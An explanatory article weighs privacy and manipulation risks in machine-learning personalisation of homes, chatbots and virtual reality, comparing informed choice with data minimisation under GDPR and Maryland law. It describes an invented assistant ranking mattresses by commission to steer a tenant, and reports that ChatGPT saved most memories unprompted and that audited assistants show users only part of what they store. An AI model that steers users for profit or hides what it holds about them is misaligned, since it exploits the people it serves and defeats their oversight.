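# Privacy and manipulation risks in environments personalised by machine learning

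## How a system tailors a space or product to a person

A personalised environment is a physical space, virtual scene, interface or product range that a system adjusts to a particular person. Examples include a flat whose heating follows one tenant's hours and a shop whose front page differs from customer to customer. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data rather than following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. They draw on behavioural data, which are records of what a person does (movements, purchases, clicks, speech, use of devices), and demographic data, which are details about the groups a person belongs to, such as age, sex, income, ethnicity or religion. People sometimes provide these demographic details themselves, but the system often guesses them.

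One worry about personalisation is privacy, because heating that suits a tenant's hours requires somebody to hold a record of when the tenant is at home. Another is manipulation, because a model that can predict which sofa a person will like can also help a seller pick the most profitable one.

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

People use "personalised" for almost anything that differs between users, which makes the discussion confusing. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani et al., 2026), a paper about social robots, distinguishes three terms by who starts the change, how it happens and what it covers.

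In customisation, the user chooses settings, such as a robot's voice or how often it sends notifications, and they stay the same until the user changes them. In adaptation, the system responds to the current situation, as when a robot turns to face whoever is speaking. It needs no lasting record of the speaker to do this. In personalisation, the system keeps a model of one individual and revises it as it learns more about them. For example, a robot tutor may change its feedback to match one child's pace of learning.

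The same terms apply to a flat. A thermostat that someone sets to 20 degrees is customisation, and a hall light that comes on when anyone walks past is adaptation. Heating that starts at 6.40 because the system has learned that this tenant gets up at seven is personalisation. Andriella and colleagues treat the terms as regions on a continuum, and real products mix them.

People who customise a system at least know what they have told it. The main reason to go beyond customisation is the work it involves. Andriella and colleagues point out that it takes effort and puts users with little time, skill or confidence at a disadvantage. They also note that a machine can learn little about a person from a brief encounter, but can build a deeper model through repeated contact. A home assistant may run for years, so the home is close to the ideal place to build such a model.

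### One turn of the loop

In this invented example, Ruth and Tomek share a two-bedroom flat. Ruth bought an assistant and set it up on her own account. It runs the heating and lights, and suggests furniture on a screen in the kitchen. The company behind it earns a commission on each sale. Dalia, who cleans the flat on Thursday mornings, is a bystander, meaning a person whose data a personalised environment collects although someone else owns or configured it. Tomek lives in the flat, but he is nearly a bystander too, because he never saw the set-up screens either.

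Andriella and colleagues divide the process into input, modelling and output. *From Adaptation to Intelligence*, a review of research on personalised virtual reality (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), lists five stages, from collecting input to evaluating feedback. Six steps suit the flat better, with storage as a separate step, because somebody can later open, sell or delete a stored profile.

The assistant first collects data. Motion sensors log movement in each room, the thermostat logs every change, the microphone picks up requests, and Ruth's shopping account holds her past orders. Ruth also entered her age during set-up. More detailed sensing generally allows better tailoring but, as Andriella and colleagues warn, it also exposes more than people mean to disclose.

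The system then infers things about a person that the person did not state. For three weeks the sensors record a light in Tomek's room at three in the morning, and the thermostat log shows him turning up the heating around noon. The system infers that he sleeps badly. That could be right, but the records would look much the same if he were working for an employer eight time zones away. The system also labels a voice it detects only on Thursdays, together with the noise of a vacuum cleaner, as "cleaner", and it may guess Dalia's age and first language from the way she speaks.

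The system then stores its facts and inferences about a person in a profile, which it uses to tailor its behaviour to them. Tomek's profile might contain the line "poor sleeper, 70% confidence". It is stored under Ruth's account, so Ruth may be able to open it, but Tomek cannot. Dalia's three hours a week give the system little history to work from. Andriella and colleagues describe this as the "cold start", in which a system has too little history to predict anything well and may fall back on stereotypes.

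Now the system chooses what to change. It cools Tomek's room at eleven and dims the hall light. It also has a space to fill on the kitchen screen, and "poor sleeper" points to a mattress. Suppose the catalogue holds two. The system predicts a 20% chance that Tomek buys the first, which pays £15 in commission, and a 10% chance that he buys the second, which pays £40. The expected commission is then

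first mattress: 0.20 × £15 = £3

second mattress: 0.10 × £40 = £4

A system that ranks mattresses by how likely Tomek is to buy them shows him the first one, while a system that ranks them by expected commission uses the same profile to show him the second. He cannot tell from the screen which rule the system is using.

In the last two steps, the system observes the response and updates. Tomek looks at the mattress every morning for a week and buys it. The system logs the sale and raises its confidence that he sleeps badly to 80%. The sale is weaker evidence than it looks, since he may have bought the mattress only because he kept seeing it at breakfast. The next loop therefore runs on data that the previous one helped to produce. If the suggestions have changed what Tomek wants, this is a preference shift, meaning a change in a person's wants caused by the system's own choices. Ruth eats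 breakfast in the same kitchen and may wonder why the screen keeps offering mattresses. This kind of disclosure, in which onlookers learn private facts from how a system has tailored its output, is called behavioural leakage.

### Remembering a fact and inferring one

Tomek's profile might include both his birthday, which he mentioned, and his supposed insomnia, which the system guessed. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe this difference as two hops in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The first hop extracts a fact from what the user wrote, and they call the result memory. The second hop, which they call inference, uses general knowledge about how people live and work to draw a conclusion that the user never stated.

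Their example is a woman who asks a chatbot to help with an email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her relationship with her manager or her illness, but a model can make a plausible guess at all three. In their illustration of how this works, she mentions that she can still send a client handoff that night. This produces the entry "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", with a confidence of 78%.

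A remembered fact is fairly easy to check because the user either said it or did not. But an inference can be wrong even when all the facts it is based on are right, and it may well remain after the user deletes the message it came from.

Commercial products blur the line. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, and offers a separate setting that lets ChatGPT draw on past chats. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, looked at what the memory feature had saved in practice. They examined data from 80 users who had requested copies of their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and found 2,050 memory entries. Only 84 of these, about 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT had started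 the rest unprompted. A search for key phrases will miss some requests, so the true share is probably a little higher, but it would have to be enormously higher to match the help page's description. (Dash and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation elsewhere does allow ChatGPT to save useful details without a request.)

The researchers found that 84% of those entries rested directly on what the user had said, and that 52% contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure over career decisions. People tell chatbots intimate things, so a system can build an intimate profile even with very little inference. OpenAI now also runs a background process, which it calls dreaming, that combines material from many conversations into one memory without a user's request.

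Memory pages are also incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, concludes that users can see only a fraction of what these assistants store about them. In its plainest test, ChatGPT showed 39.8% of the total as stored memory, Replika 38.6% and Claude 25.3%, while Gemini and Copilot showed nothing.

### What companies and researchers have built by 2026

Home assistants come closest to Ruth's flat. Amazon (2025) says Alexa+, its assistant built on language models, knows what a customer has bought, watched and listened to. Customers can also add facts, such as a daughter's vegetarian diet. Amazon lists a camera, audio, ultrasound and Wi-Fi radar among the sensors in its newer Echo devices, and gives the example of a morning routine that starts when Alexa recognises a specific person. The late-2026 range described in Amazon's *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation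 of Alexa* adds a speaker with a camera, and a map of the home that shows where every connected device is.

According to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*, by contrast, the assistant in the Google Home app saves a household fact only when someone requests or confirms it, except during the first set-up. A user who has saved blue as a favourite colour can then ask for living room lights in that colour. This is close to customisation by conversation. But the person who confirms a fact may not be the person it concerns. Android Authority reported in May 2026 that a parent can save the nanny's name, Alice, and later ask a speaker when the nanny came home. According to the report, Gemini, Google's language model, may then search the camera history for a familiar face tagged as Alice. Alice is in much the same position as Dalia. She may also be a user, since Google's *Gemini for Home* presents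 the assistant as a help to visitors and guests.

In May 2026 Amazon merged its shopping assistant Rufus into Alexa+ for US customers, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Amazon says that Alexa devices and the shop now share conversations and preferences. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks an Echo to remember a nephew's fifth birthday, and the shopping app later suggests gifts for that age. Another example goes beyond memory to a small inference. Alexa works out which dishwasher a customer owns from an earlier search for detergent pods for a Bosch model, so when the customer types in an error code, it gives advice for the right machine. Customers can also ask the assistant what it knows about them and correct it.

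Interior-design generators are less advanced. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Creating spatial visualizations using fine-tuned interior design style models*, tested an image generator on 25 room styles, found that it handled some poorly, such as Brutalism and Zen, and trained it further on design knowledge. The user still names the style, so this is customisation rather than personalisation. Liu and Ran (2024), in *Indoor Space Centralized Design and User Demand Analysis*, instead sort housing customers into four groups by age, income and family size and propose to design rooms from the results. Their evidence that this produces better rooms is weak. The approach shows how tailoring to a group can be mistaken for tailoring to a person, since a 62-year-old who lives alone would get a room designed for people over 60 in small households, regardless of their own tastes.

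Virtual reality systems can collect data directly from the user's body. Li and colleagues describe a horror game whose designers measured players' brain activity and the electrical response of their skin as signs of engagement and stress, and adjusted the difficulty to match. A game can adapt this way without keeping data about a player after the session, but if it stores a record of what frightened them, it has created a profile.

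### What people disagree about

Five terms come up throughout the debate:

- Consent is a person's informed and voluntary agreement to a particular use of their data.
- Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect, use and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose.
- Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.
- Steering is influencing a person's choices towards a goal of the system or its operator, whether or not this is objectionable.
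- Manipulation is steering that works by hiding itself or by exploiting a weakness in the person's judgement.

Showing the mattress offer on the kitchen screen is steering under either ranking rule. It would be closer to manipulation if the system saved the offer for 3:30 in the morning, when Tomek is most desperate.

Some people think informed choice is enough protection. On this view, if Ruth and Tomek are told plainly what the assistant does and can refuse it, the rest is their own business. Critics want limits on what the assistant collects and infers whatever anyone has agreed to, partly because nobody asked Dalia and partly because a record of Tomek's nights is a hazard as soon as it exists. A third group thinks the use of the record matters more than the record itself, and sees steering as the main harm. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much a system can infer from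 ordinary behaviour, whether its guesses fit the person, and whether consent works in a flat with three people and one account. It also matters whether personal data makes steering more effective, whether the heating would run just as well with less of it, and how much of this the law already covers.

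## The case for personalisation with informed choice

People who think informed choice is enough protection argue that a uniform environment is also somebody's choice, usually one that suits a majority. They say personalisation helps the people whom that choice serves badly. They also argue that, since people differ in what they mind sharing, a blanket limit on data would override many people's preferences. On this view, people instead need plain notice, settings that work and the freedom to leave.

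### Uniform settings also favour somebody

Suppose the landlord removed Ruth and Tomek's assistant and fixed every flat in the building at 20 degrees. Nobody would hold a record of Tomek's nights any more. But the landlord would still have picked 20, and a tenant who is 85 and at home all day might be cold.

People do seem to differ in ways that a single setting misses. Ihianle (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, tried to predict how warm or cool individuals wanted to be, and found that no one algorithm or set of measurements worked best for everybody. Ihianle concludes that a separate model for each person represents their preferences better than one model for the whole population. (Better prediction doesn't make anyone more comfortable by itself, since the heating still has to act on it.)

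*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about chatbots. Developers shape a chatbot's manner and values partly by asking people to judge its answers. According to the paper, fewer than 100 people typically did this judging, under guidelines from a few researchers, while hundreds of millions used the resulting chatbots. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early system favoured Western customs. Kirk and colleagues compare a shared default to an off-the-shelf suit, which fits people of average build well.

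### What tailoring has achieved so far

Some of the firmest figures come from home cooling. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in Ontario with Ecobee, a thermostat maker. Most households there pay more for electricity at busy times of day. In August 2019 Ecobee invited a random group of customers to switch on a feature that cools the home before the expensive hours and lets it warm up during them. The researchers analysed 2,133 thermostats, 1,319 of them in the invited group.

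Between 11 am and 5 pm, the feature cut the air conditioner's running time by about 44 minutes, or 88%. On average, it moved rooms about a quarter of a degree further from the temperature people preferred. Two-thirds of households noticed no loss of comfort, and the discomfort mainly affected people who were usually at home during the day. Each household saved only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, though the savings would add up across a province.

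The trial also tested something close to the arrangement that supporters of informed choice recommend. Customers used a slider from 1 to 5 to set how aggressively the feature worked, with 1 in effect turning it off, and they could override it at the thermostat. They occasionally overrode it but did not go on to disable it. Blonz and colleagues take this as a sign that people were not just putting up with a default. However, the slider was set to 4 by default, and although the customers had volunteered to share anonymised data with researchers, they did not know that this was an experiment.

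The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises two earlier field experiments with less encouraging results. Of 1,385 volunteer households, some received a free smart thermostat and the others kept their old one. Over 18 months the new thermostats had no significant effect on energy use, and some estimates put electricity use up by 2.3% and gas by 4.2%. People kept overriding the schedule with less efficient settings. These results are compatible with the Ontario one, because the households there already owned smart thermostats and had afternoon prices to avoid. Still, defenders of user control have to accept that users will sometimes cancel the benefit.

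Heating that responds to whether anyone is home might save more. Arabzadeh and Frank (2025), in *A Simple Physics-Informed Assessment of Smart Thermostat Strategies for Luxembourg’s Single-Family Homes*, estimate that it would cut heating demand by 12.9%. That figure comes from a simulation, so it does not account for real tenants interfering with the system. The saving also depends on detecting when the house is empty, which is information a burglar could use.

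Much of the evidence from virtual reality concerns training. In *Your Eyes Controlled the Game*, Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni (2025) trained a model on data from 74 people to estimate mental effort from eye movements, pulse and skin response. They then ran ten-minute attention exercises with 54 participants, in which either the model or the participants' own ratings set the difficulty. Both methods settled at the same difficulty on the attention task alone. When participants also had to do mental arithmetic, the model raised the difficulty further than their own ratings did, with no loss of performance and no extra frustration.

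Ten minutes is too short to show whether anyone's attention improved afterwards. The result is also awkward for the case for informed choice, which depends on people being good judges of themselves, because the model did better by overriding what people said about themselves.

*Too Hard, Too Easy, Just Right* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a firefighting simulator that makes a virtual fire spread faster or slower depending on how the trainee is doing. Trainees finished within the target time more often than with fixed scenarios or existing adaptive ones, and found the challenge more appropriate. The simulator tracks where trainees are and how much fire they have put out, but has no explicit model of them. This is adaptation rather than personalisation, so the results support responding to people but do not show that anyone needs to keep a profile of them.

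Accessibility is probably the most persuasive argument for personalisation, because a standard design can exclude some people altogether. Li and colleagues describe one team that built fourteen visual and audio aids for people with low vision. Another let wheelchair users enter their chair's measurements and explore an unfamiliar place virtually, which increased their confidence. A third made a rhythm game for older adults that adjusted its difficulty, and the players' gains on standard cognitive tests lasted six months after the training ended. But Li and colleagues warn that most studies of personalised virtual reality measure only short-term effects, and that people might come to depend on the adjustments.

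The wheelchair users typed in their own measurements. They knew what they were disclosing and why, and could see what they got for it. Informed choice works very well for this kind of customisation, but it is harder when the system guesses the information instead.

### Defaults that fit the person

Few people want to configure everything they own. In *Affording Choice*, a review of a book by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, Doerfler imagines Amazon choosing your toilet paper and Netflix choosing your films unless you override them. Such defaults are attractive because they free time for other things.

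Sunstein had set out the reasoning in *Deciding by Default*. Whether to give everyone the same default or make everyone choose depends largely on the cost of making decisions and the cost of getting them wrong. A personalised default can reduce both. Take an invented block of 100 flats, where one standard heating schedule suits 70 tenants and a bad schedule costs a tenant £10 in discomfort and wasted fuel. Making everyone choose takes £4 worth of each tenant's time and gets every schedule right. A system that predicts schedules gets 90 right and asks nobody anything. The total costs are

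standard schedule: 30 × £10 = £300

everyone chooses: 100 × £4 = £400

predicted schedule: 10 × £10 = £100

Prediction is better than the standard schedule by £200, or £2 a flat, before counting whatever tenants lose by having a system monitor them. If that loss averages more than £2 a flat, the standard schedule is better.

In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), the law professors Porat and Strahilevitz applied this thinking to the law. Their main example is what happens to the property of someone who dies without a will. They cite research in which 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, against 34% of married mothers, and ask why the law should assume the same wishes for both. They concede that defaults based on sex alone are crude and can reinforce stereotypes, and they prefer defaults that combine many traits and habits.

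Porat and Strahilevitz propose finding those defaults by giving a small group of people, whom they call "guinea pigs", full information and plenty of time to choose. Everyone else would start with the choices of the guinea pigs they most resemble. In Ruth's case, a few hundred households would study the assistant's settings carefully, and she would begin with the settings that households like hers had picked. This is a clever answer to the complaint that nobody reads the terms, because the guinea pigs would have read them. Porat and Strahilevitz would tailor warnings in the same way, so that a parent whose child has a peanut allergy sees the peanut warning and a man who lives alone doesn't have to read about risks in pregnancy. This would make notices shorter, which might lead more people to read them.

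However, a default based on people's past behaviour can keep them repeating it after their circumstances change. Suppose Ruth furnished the flat when she was short of money. Two years and a pay rise later, the kitchen screen still shows her the cheapest range. She buys from what she sees, so each purchase confirms the profile.

Porat and Strahilevitz reply that the traits behind many such choices are stable in adults. In one study they cite, which followed people from age 33 to 42, personality scores at the two ages had an average correlation of 0.85 for men and 0.78 for women, where 1 is a perfect match. Over several decades, they note, the correlation is much lower, at 0.20 to 0.38 for some traits. They add that anyone whose life has changed, for example through divorce or bankruptcy, could reject personalised defaults and take the standard ones. They are even open to making the standard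 terms the default, with personalisation only for people who ask for it.

The right to reject is the stronger part of this reply, because you can learn little from someone's stable personality about which sofa they can now afford. But Ruth will use that right only if she realises that she is seeing a narrow range, and she can't compare her screen with another customer's. A designer could help by regularly mixing in products that no one would predict from her record.

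### People mind different things

People's privacy preferences vary as much as their tastes in heating. Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019) surveyed American adults, weighting the sample to match the census, and found that they differed over common uses of their data by big technology firms. Porat and Strahilevitz cite a finding that about 16% of Americans say no company's use of their personal information would cross a line for them.

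Supporters of informed choice therefore argue that a blanket limit is itself an imposition. A ban on storing night-time movement would suit Tomek, but a neighbour with epilepsy might badly want that record, and they see no reason why Tomek's preference should decide for both. The argument has merit, but it assumes that each person's choice affects only that person. In the shared kitchen, Ruth's choice also determines what the microphone picks up from Dalia.

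Personalised defaults could also apply to privacy. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest that if a consumer's profile shows that they care about privacy, their browser should automatically ask websites not to track them. They admit this is paradoxical, because somebody has to profile a person to discover that the person dislikes profiling. They also report that when a US law let financial firms share consumers' data by default, only about one in 200 consumers opted out. When so few people opt out, whoever sets the default decides for nearly everyone. This makes a well-fitted default valuable, but it also makes the freedom to opt out look like weaker protection.

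### The controls this view relies on

For choice to protect Tomek, he needs four controls:

- Viewing and editing the profile. He finds "poor sleeper, 70% confidence" and changes it to "works late".
- Permission for each purpose. He lets the system use his hours to run the heating, and forbids it to use them to sell him a mattress.
- Deletion. He erases the night-time records and also whatever the system has concluded from them.
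- A non-personalised mode. He gets a standard heating schedule and the same catalogue as everyone else.

Amazon's assistant already offers a version of the first. The non-personalised mode matters most to the argument, because the freedom to opt out of personalisation is of little use if people who opt out are left with a cold flat.

AI might make these controls easier to use. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 23 people, including device owners, people who live with devices they don't control, developers and regulators. The participants tried an Alexa device connected to ChatGPT. They hoped for alerts as a device collects data, simpler settings with voice control, and personalised advice. The researchers also imagine permissions that change as a child grows up. With a tool like this, Dalia could ask the kitchen speaker what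 it records on Thursdays without needing Ruth's password.

These are hopes, and the interviews could not show whether such an assistant would answer Dalia correctly. Albayaydh and colleagues also warn that tailoring privacy settings to a household could reproduce its inequalities. If Ruth configures the assistant, it may learn Ruth's idea of what Dalia should know.

### What has to be true for choice to be enough

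The view depends on two factual claims. The first is that people can understand and control what a system infers about them, as well as what they tell it. Tomek can judge whether he minds sharing his thermostat log, but he cannot judge whether he minds being labelled a "poor sleeper" if he doesn't know that a system could infer this from the log.

The case also assumes that steering is either weak or easy to spot, so that a person who has agreed to personalisation still makes their own decisions. Even leading supporters don't take this for granted. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues for "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help consumers overcome poor information and biases that leave them worse off later, and sees personalisation as a way for these systems to respect people's freedom. But Sunstein also warns that they could deceive or manipulate people, and considers legal safeguards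 necessary.

One small experiment suggests that people can enjoy tailoring without noticing it. In *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025), 15 pilots trained in a simulator that adjusted the difficulty to their mental workload, and in one that followed a fixed order. Ten preferred the adaptive version. Ten noticed that the order of difficulty differed between the two, but none explicitly noticed that the simulator was responding to their own workload. After the researchers explained this, one pilot said the pattern was recognisable, as it had started hard, become easier and then harder again. Missing the tailoring did the pilots no harm, since they and the trainers wanted the same thing. A shopper whose screen favours the mattress with the £40 commission would have even less information, because nobody explains the tailoring afterwards.

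## The case for collecting and inferring less

People who want limits on collection and inference would object even if the company behind Ruth and Tomek's assistant were entirely honest, never showed Tomek a mattress, and used his data only to run the heating. The company would still hold a log of when Tomek is awake in his bedroom and a guess about his health. Its good intentions would not stop a thief from copying the log or a new owner from finding another use for it.

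A user's consent would not prevent the harms of data collection and inference. We don't let landlords rent out flats with dangerous wiring, even to tenants who would agree to it, and supporters of limits want similar rules for data.

### What can go wrong once a record exists

*PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people who design AI products to spot privacy risks. The tool uses a published taxonomy of 12 types of AI privacy risk, adapted from an older one by the law professor Daniel Solove. Four of the types closely fit a home assistant: aggregation, secondary use, exclusion and insecurity.

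The researchers showed an early version to 11 people who work on AI and privacy. One, who worked on an AI agent for customers, had not initially thought about how much sensitive data the agent's abilities required. Another had considered privacy risks only as a matter of legal compliance. The sample is tiny and came from the researchers' own contacts, but it suggests how people who mean no harm can build a risky product.

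Aggregation means combining pieces of data that each reveal little on their own. The standard example is the American store chain Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, points out that customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be shocked that it knows they are pregnant.

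Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered from its users and used it to try to influence voters. In a milder example, described in Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, Amazon employed workers to listen to conversations with Alexa, which users probably did not expect.

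Exclusion means keeping people from knowing what a system holds about them, so they cannot correct it. In the *FORGETMENOT* audit, Gemini and Copilot showed users none of the information the systems had stored. Tomek is even worse off because his profile is in Ruth's account.

Insecurity is the risk of a breach. Maryland's Attorney General received fewer than 1,000 breach notices in 2019 and more than 1,500 in 2023 (*OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report*, 2025). The 2023 breaches affected more than 3 million residents, in a state of about 6 million. These figures cover companies of every kind, not just makers of home devices, but thieves can only take data that a company has kept. If the assistant deleted its records of Tomek's nights once it had learned his heating schedule, a breach could not expose them.

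Outsiders can also demand a record. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting telephone metadata, such as who called whom and when, from phone companies, which had not created those records for intelligence agencies. The evidence on insurers is thinner. Nissenbaum cites a 2018 ProPublica report on health insurers gathering details about people's lives. She adds a hypothetical case in which a medical insurer buys a fitness-tracking company, so it owns the step counts and weights it uses to predict heart disease and doesn't have to demand them.

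### Contextual integrity

The heating needs some information to work, so supporters of limits need a way to tell acceptable flows of information from unacceptable ones. Nissenbaum offers one in contextual integrity, which defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from. She rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or collecting as little as possible. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income gives up no privacy, because people expect this when someone rents a flat.

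She describes each flow with five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Consent is one such condition, as are confidentiality, payment, legal duty and reciprocity (Ruth may hear Tomek pacing at night, and he can hear her too). If any of the five parameters changes, the flow may break the norm.

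Here is what happens when motion data from Tomek's bedroom reaches a furniture seller:

| Parameter | Heating the room | Selling furniture |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tomek, as a resident | Tomek, as a possible customer |
| Sender | The sensor in his bedroom | The assistant company |
| Recipient | The assistant company, as heating provider | A furniture seller |
| Type of information | Movement in a room | Poor sleep |
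| Transmission principle | Only for running the heating | In return for payment |

All five have changed, even though the sensor readings are the same. The company might reply that Ruth accepted a clause about sharing data with partners, but that addresses only the last row at best.

A flow that breaks a norm can still be an improvement, so Nissenbaum would go on to ask how it affects people's interests, whether it fits ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. The seller gains a promising customer, and Tomek might gain a good mattress. But the flow does badly on fairness, because the seller learns about a weakness of Tomek's without his knowing. It also poorly serves the purpose of a bedroom, which is rest. Nissenbaum notes that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Tomek might similarly tape over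 the sensor, which would also stop the heating from working.

The test does not always favour the person the data is about. Nissenbaum thinks it can justify passing a patient's details to public health officials against the patient's wishes, if that helps contain a disease.

One weakness of Nissenbaum's theory is that bedroom sensors are too new to have settled norms. Nissenbaum concedes that new practices often have no clear precedent, and that critics may see existing norms as the preferences of the powerful. Another problem arises when one company runs both the heating and the shop, as Amazon can, because the data then reaches no new recipient. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information, which would cover the mattress offer.

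### From a sensor reading to a diagnosis

The company can also reply that it obtained the motion readings lawfully, so it may draw conclusions from them, just as Ruth may draw conclusions from the footsteps. Nissenbaum says this reasoning dominates privacy regulation, and she thinks it confuses what is possible with what is defensible. She compares it to defending the building of a fertiliser bomb on the grounds that each ingredient is harmless.

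Restrictions on a product can also extend to its ingredients. In 2011 the US government proposed a registration scheme for people buying more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, which can be used to make bombs. Calls to restrict the flow of Social Security numbers succeeded once it became clear how much fraud the numbers made possible. By this reasoning, a motion log that reveals how someone sleeps deserves the same protection as a record of their sleep.

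The case against relying on consent is strongest when sensor readings can reveal more than they appear to. Nissenbaum describes a manufacturer of systems for large buildings who insisted that privacy was not a design concern because the sensors recorded only temperature, light and motion. If the manufacturer couldn't see what the readings might reveal, a tenant is unlikely to. She argues that treating consent to such readings as sufficient "makes a mockery of choice", because people can't choose something they don't understand.

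The same readings are a problem for her theory, because people have norms about who may know that Tomek sleeps badly, but none about an electrical pulse at 3.07 am. A designer also may not know what later software will infer from that pulse. She admits that she has no clear recommendations, but she wants companies to bear the burden of showing that their inferences do no harm, and writes that "Intent to harm is an insufficient standard." Data minimisation is cruder than contextual integrity, but a company can apply it to the pulse without knowing what software will later infer.

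### Purpose and necessity in European law

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not process it further in ways incompatible with them. The data minimisation principle in the same article requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, adds that an organisation should settle the purpose when it collects the data.

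The second principle depends on the first. If the purpose is to heat Tomek's room to suit his hours, the system needs only a rough schedule of when he is in. It does not need the kitchen microphone, Ruth's past orders or a minute-by-minute log from last winter. But if the purpose is "improving your experience", that purpose could justify collecting all of these, because any of them might help.

European regulators objected to vague purposes for collecting data before the GDPR existed. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013) reports that a 2013 opinion by the Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, gave "improving user experience" as an example of a vague purpose. According to *EU watchdog turns its attention to privacy policies and data notices*, from the marketing trade body DMA, the regulators also rejected "marketing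 purposes" and "IT security purposes" unless the organisation explained them further.

A company may still reuse data if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. In its press release on the opinion, the Article 29 Working Party (2013) told organisations to consider how the purposes are related, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use affects people, and what safeguards exist. Using Tomek's thermostat log to detect a broken radiator would probably be compatible, but using it to sell him a mattress probably would not, because that has little to do with heating, would surprise him and concerns his health.

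However, the company still defines the purpose. It could announce from the start that it collects night-time movement "to recommend furniture suited to your sleep". That purpose is specific enough, and the log is plainly relevant to it. Other parts of the GDPR might stop the company, but the necessity test alone would restrict it much less.

### Maryland's stricter test

The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, in force since 1 October 2025, tries to stop companies from collecting more data just by announcing another purpose. According to the Maryland Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*, a company may collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the consumer requested. Collecting sensitive data, which includes health data, must be "strictly necessary" to the requested product, and the company may not sell that data at all.

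Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* explains that Maryland's limit on sensitive data applies "irrespective of consumer consent". Critics of relying on informed choice favour binding rules of this kind.

Lawyers disagree about how new Maryland's rule for ordinary data is. Bloomberg Government calls it the status quo, while Byte Back's *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2024) counts the state's minimisation provisions as new among the states and contrasts them with Colorado's. Byte Back seems closer to being right, because the test depends on what the consumer requested. But a company could market "an assistant that gets to know you" and say that customers requested the profile itself. The Attorney General addresses this by asking how a reasonable consumer would expect the company to use the data, which still leaves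 much open to dispute.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) defines health data as personal data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health status. On a plain reading, Tomek's motion readings are ordinary data while the company uses them only to run the heating, but could become sensitive when it uses them to label him a poor sleeper. That inference would then trigger a stricter rule, under which the company couldn't keep the label even if Tomek agreed, because the heating doesn't need it.

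The Act doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, so it may not cover Dalia while she cleans. Its definition of a sale leaves out transfers in a merger or bankruptcy, so a buyer of the whole company could acquire Tomek's record. The original version of the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 541* would also have required consent before a company collected data solely for personalising content or for marketing, but legislators removed that clause.

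### Do limits protect large companies and cost useful services?

Economists have found some support for the objection that privacy law entrenches big firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted among advertising suppliers.

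Useful services may have disappeared as well. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. These are large losses, but both studies measure the effects of the GDPR as a whole, including its paperwork and the threat of fines, so they can't show how much of the damage came from data minimisation.

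A limit on reuse could even help small firms. Privacy International argues that big technology companies built up their data by dominating other markets, and that this helps them to dominate AI assistants. A rule that heating data may be used only for heating would affect Amazon more than a new thermostat maker, which has no shop where it could use the data. This is a good argument, but the evidence for it is still limited, as nobody has measured this effect as carefully as the losses.

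Lawmakers can also exempt small firms. Maryland's Act generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 residents, or 10,000 if they earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data. It also permits companies to prevent fraud, investigate security incidents and run internal operations that consumers would expect, according to Inside Privacy's *The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act*.

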